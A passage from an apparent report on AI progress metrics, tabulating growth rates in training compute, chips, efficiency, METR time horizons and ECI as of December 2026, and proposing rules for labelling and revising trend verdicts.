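The product of compute growth and efficiency growth can be more reliable than either factor when both come from the same models and capability scores. If public figures overstate compute growth, the estimate of efficiency growth is too low by the same factor, and the errors cancel. In the earlier Claude example, compute growth of 2.0× with efficiency growth of 16× gives nearly the same product as 5× with 6.6×. Errors in the 15× figure need not cancel, because its two factors come from separate estimates. With Tadepalli's range of 1.5× to 7.5× for efficiency, effective compute could be growing by 7.5× to 38× a year.

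### Why inputs and capability need separate labels

If ten times as much effective compute adds nine points to ECI, then effective compute growing 15× a year adds about 11 points a year. Exponential growth in the inputs and linear growth in the index are then the same trend on two scales. To double the yearly gain, effective compute would have to grow 15², or 225×, a year.

Reports should therefore label inputs and capability separately and not average the results. The rate ratio is 0.51 for chip sales since 2023 and 1.9 for ECI since April 2024. Their geometric mean is 0.98, which would count as "continued" although neither series qualifies for that label. The average would also depend on how many overlapping series it included. Adding training cost, for example, would give the compute estimates extra weight. Separate labels are also more useful to readers, since an electricity planner cares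 about chips and a labour ministry about what AI can do.

### The record in December 2026

The ranges in this table are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise. The table omits training cost, rated power and capital spending because they largely repeat the compute series and have even weaker data.

| Series | Span | Rate per year | Baseline | Rate ratio | Shape | Change in pace | What would change the verdict |
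|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | January 2020 to July 2025 | 5.6× in the later half | 4.5× in the earlier half | 1.13 (0.73 to 1.71) | Exponential or slightly steeper | Undetermined | Published compute for 2026 models |
| Training compute, notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.4× since February 2022 | 4.4× before | 1.0 (0.27 to 1.7, 90% interval) | Exponential | Undetermined | A longer recent period |
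| AI computing power sold | 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5× since 2024 | About 6× in 2023 | 0.51 (no interval) | Exponential since 2024 | Slowed, relative to 2023 only | A baseline covering several chip generations |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023 to 2026 | 1.49× | None | None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Another full chip generation |
| Largest AI data centre | August 2024 to November 2026 | 3.3× | None | None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Several more years of records |
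| Reinforcement-learning compute | One step, o1 to o3 | 10× in about four months | None | None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Published compute for successive models |
| Agentic inference capacity | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× (4.2× to 5.1×, 90% interval) | None | None | Undetermined | Undetermined | The same index calculated for earlier years |
| Training data, language models | 2020 to August 2025 | 2.1× since 2024 | 2.3× in 2020–2023 | 0.88 (0.38 to 1.6) | Undetermined | Undetermined | Separate counts of human-written text |
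| Algorithmic efficiency, from prices | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2× | 2.7× in 2012–2023 | 1.2 (0.4 to 1.9, 90% interval) | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yearly tests of old and new training methods |
| Effective compute | No common span | 15× | None | None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Both factors estimated from the same models |
| METR's time horizon | 2019 to early 2026 | 6.9× since 2023 | 3.6× since 2019 | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | Exponential or steeper | Undetermined | Harder tasks, with older models tested again |
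| Time horizons in six other fields | To 2025 | 1.5× to 28× | None | None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Model counts and intervals |
| ECI | December 2021 to December 2025 | 15.5 points after April 2024 | 8.3 points before | 1.9 (1.3 to 3.1, 90% interval) | Linear since September 2024 | Undetermined, probably accelerated | A new fit that includes the 2026 models |
| Anthropic's internal ECI | March 2024 to October 2026 | About 26 points | 13.6 points | 1.9 (1.1 to 2.9 across analyses) | Bends upwards | Undetermined, probably accelerated | The same bend in released models |
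| OpenAI's pretraining loss | GPT-4 to November 2026 | Faster fall since early 2026 | Nearly flat | 4 to 10 | Undetermined | Undetermined | A common test text and a known floor |

OpenAI's loss is undetermined despite its high rate ratio, because its baseline is close to zero. The loss had barely changed in almost three years, as thezvi notes.

ECI's label may be the first to change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The gain from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 works out to 19 points a year, compared with 14 on the trend. But this rate comes from two models, one of them chosen because it had just set a record, so the label should stay the same until the trend is refitted.

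### Revising the record

Four rules would keep later versions comparable:

- Keep the cut-offs at 0.67 and 1.5. Anyone who changes them should apply the new ones to the old data too.
- Date every version and keep the old ones.
- When a source revises a series, recalculate the old label before adding new models.
- Update the record on fixed dates, such as every June and December, rather than whenever a model sets a record.

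METR's original paper shows why dated versions matter. An early version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 2023–2025 growth rate within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it about 20% higher. Both figures are well inside the band for "continued", but with a cut-off of 1.15, the revision alone would have changed the label to "accelerated".

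Recalculating the old label before adding new models separates changes in the data from changes in AI. When METR switched to its new tasks, the rate ratio for models since 2023 rose from 1.2 to 1.5 with no new models added. When a full recalculation is impossible, as with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which has no new estimates for models from before 2023, the old label should stay in the record with its original date. The new version should be labeled "undetermined" until it has its own baseline.
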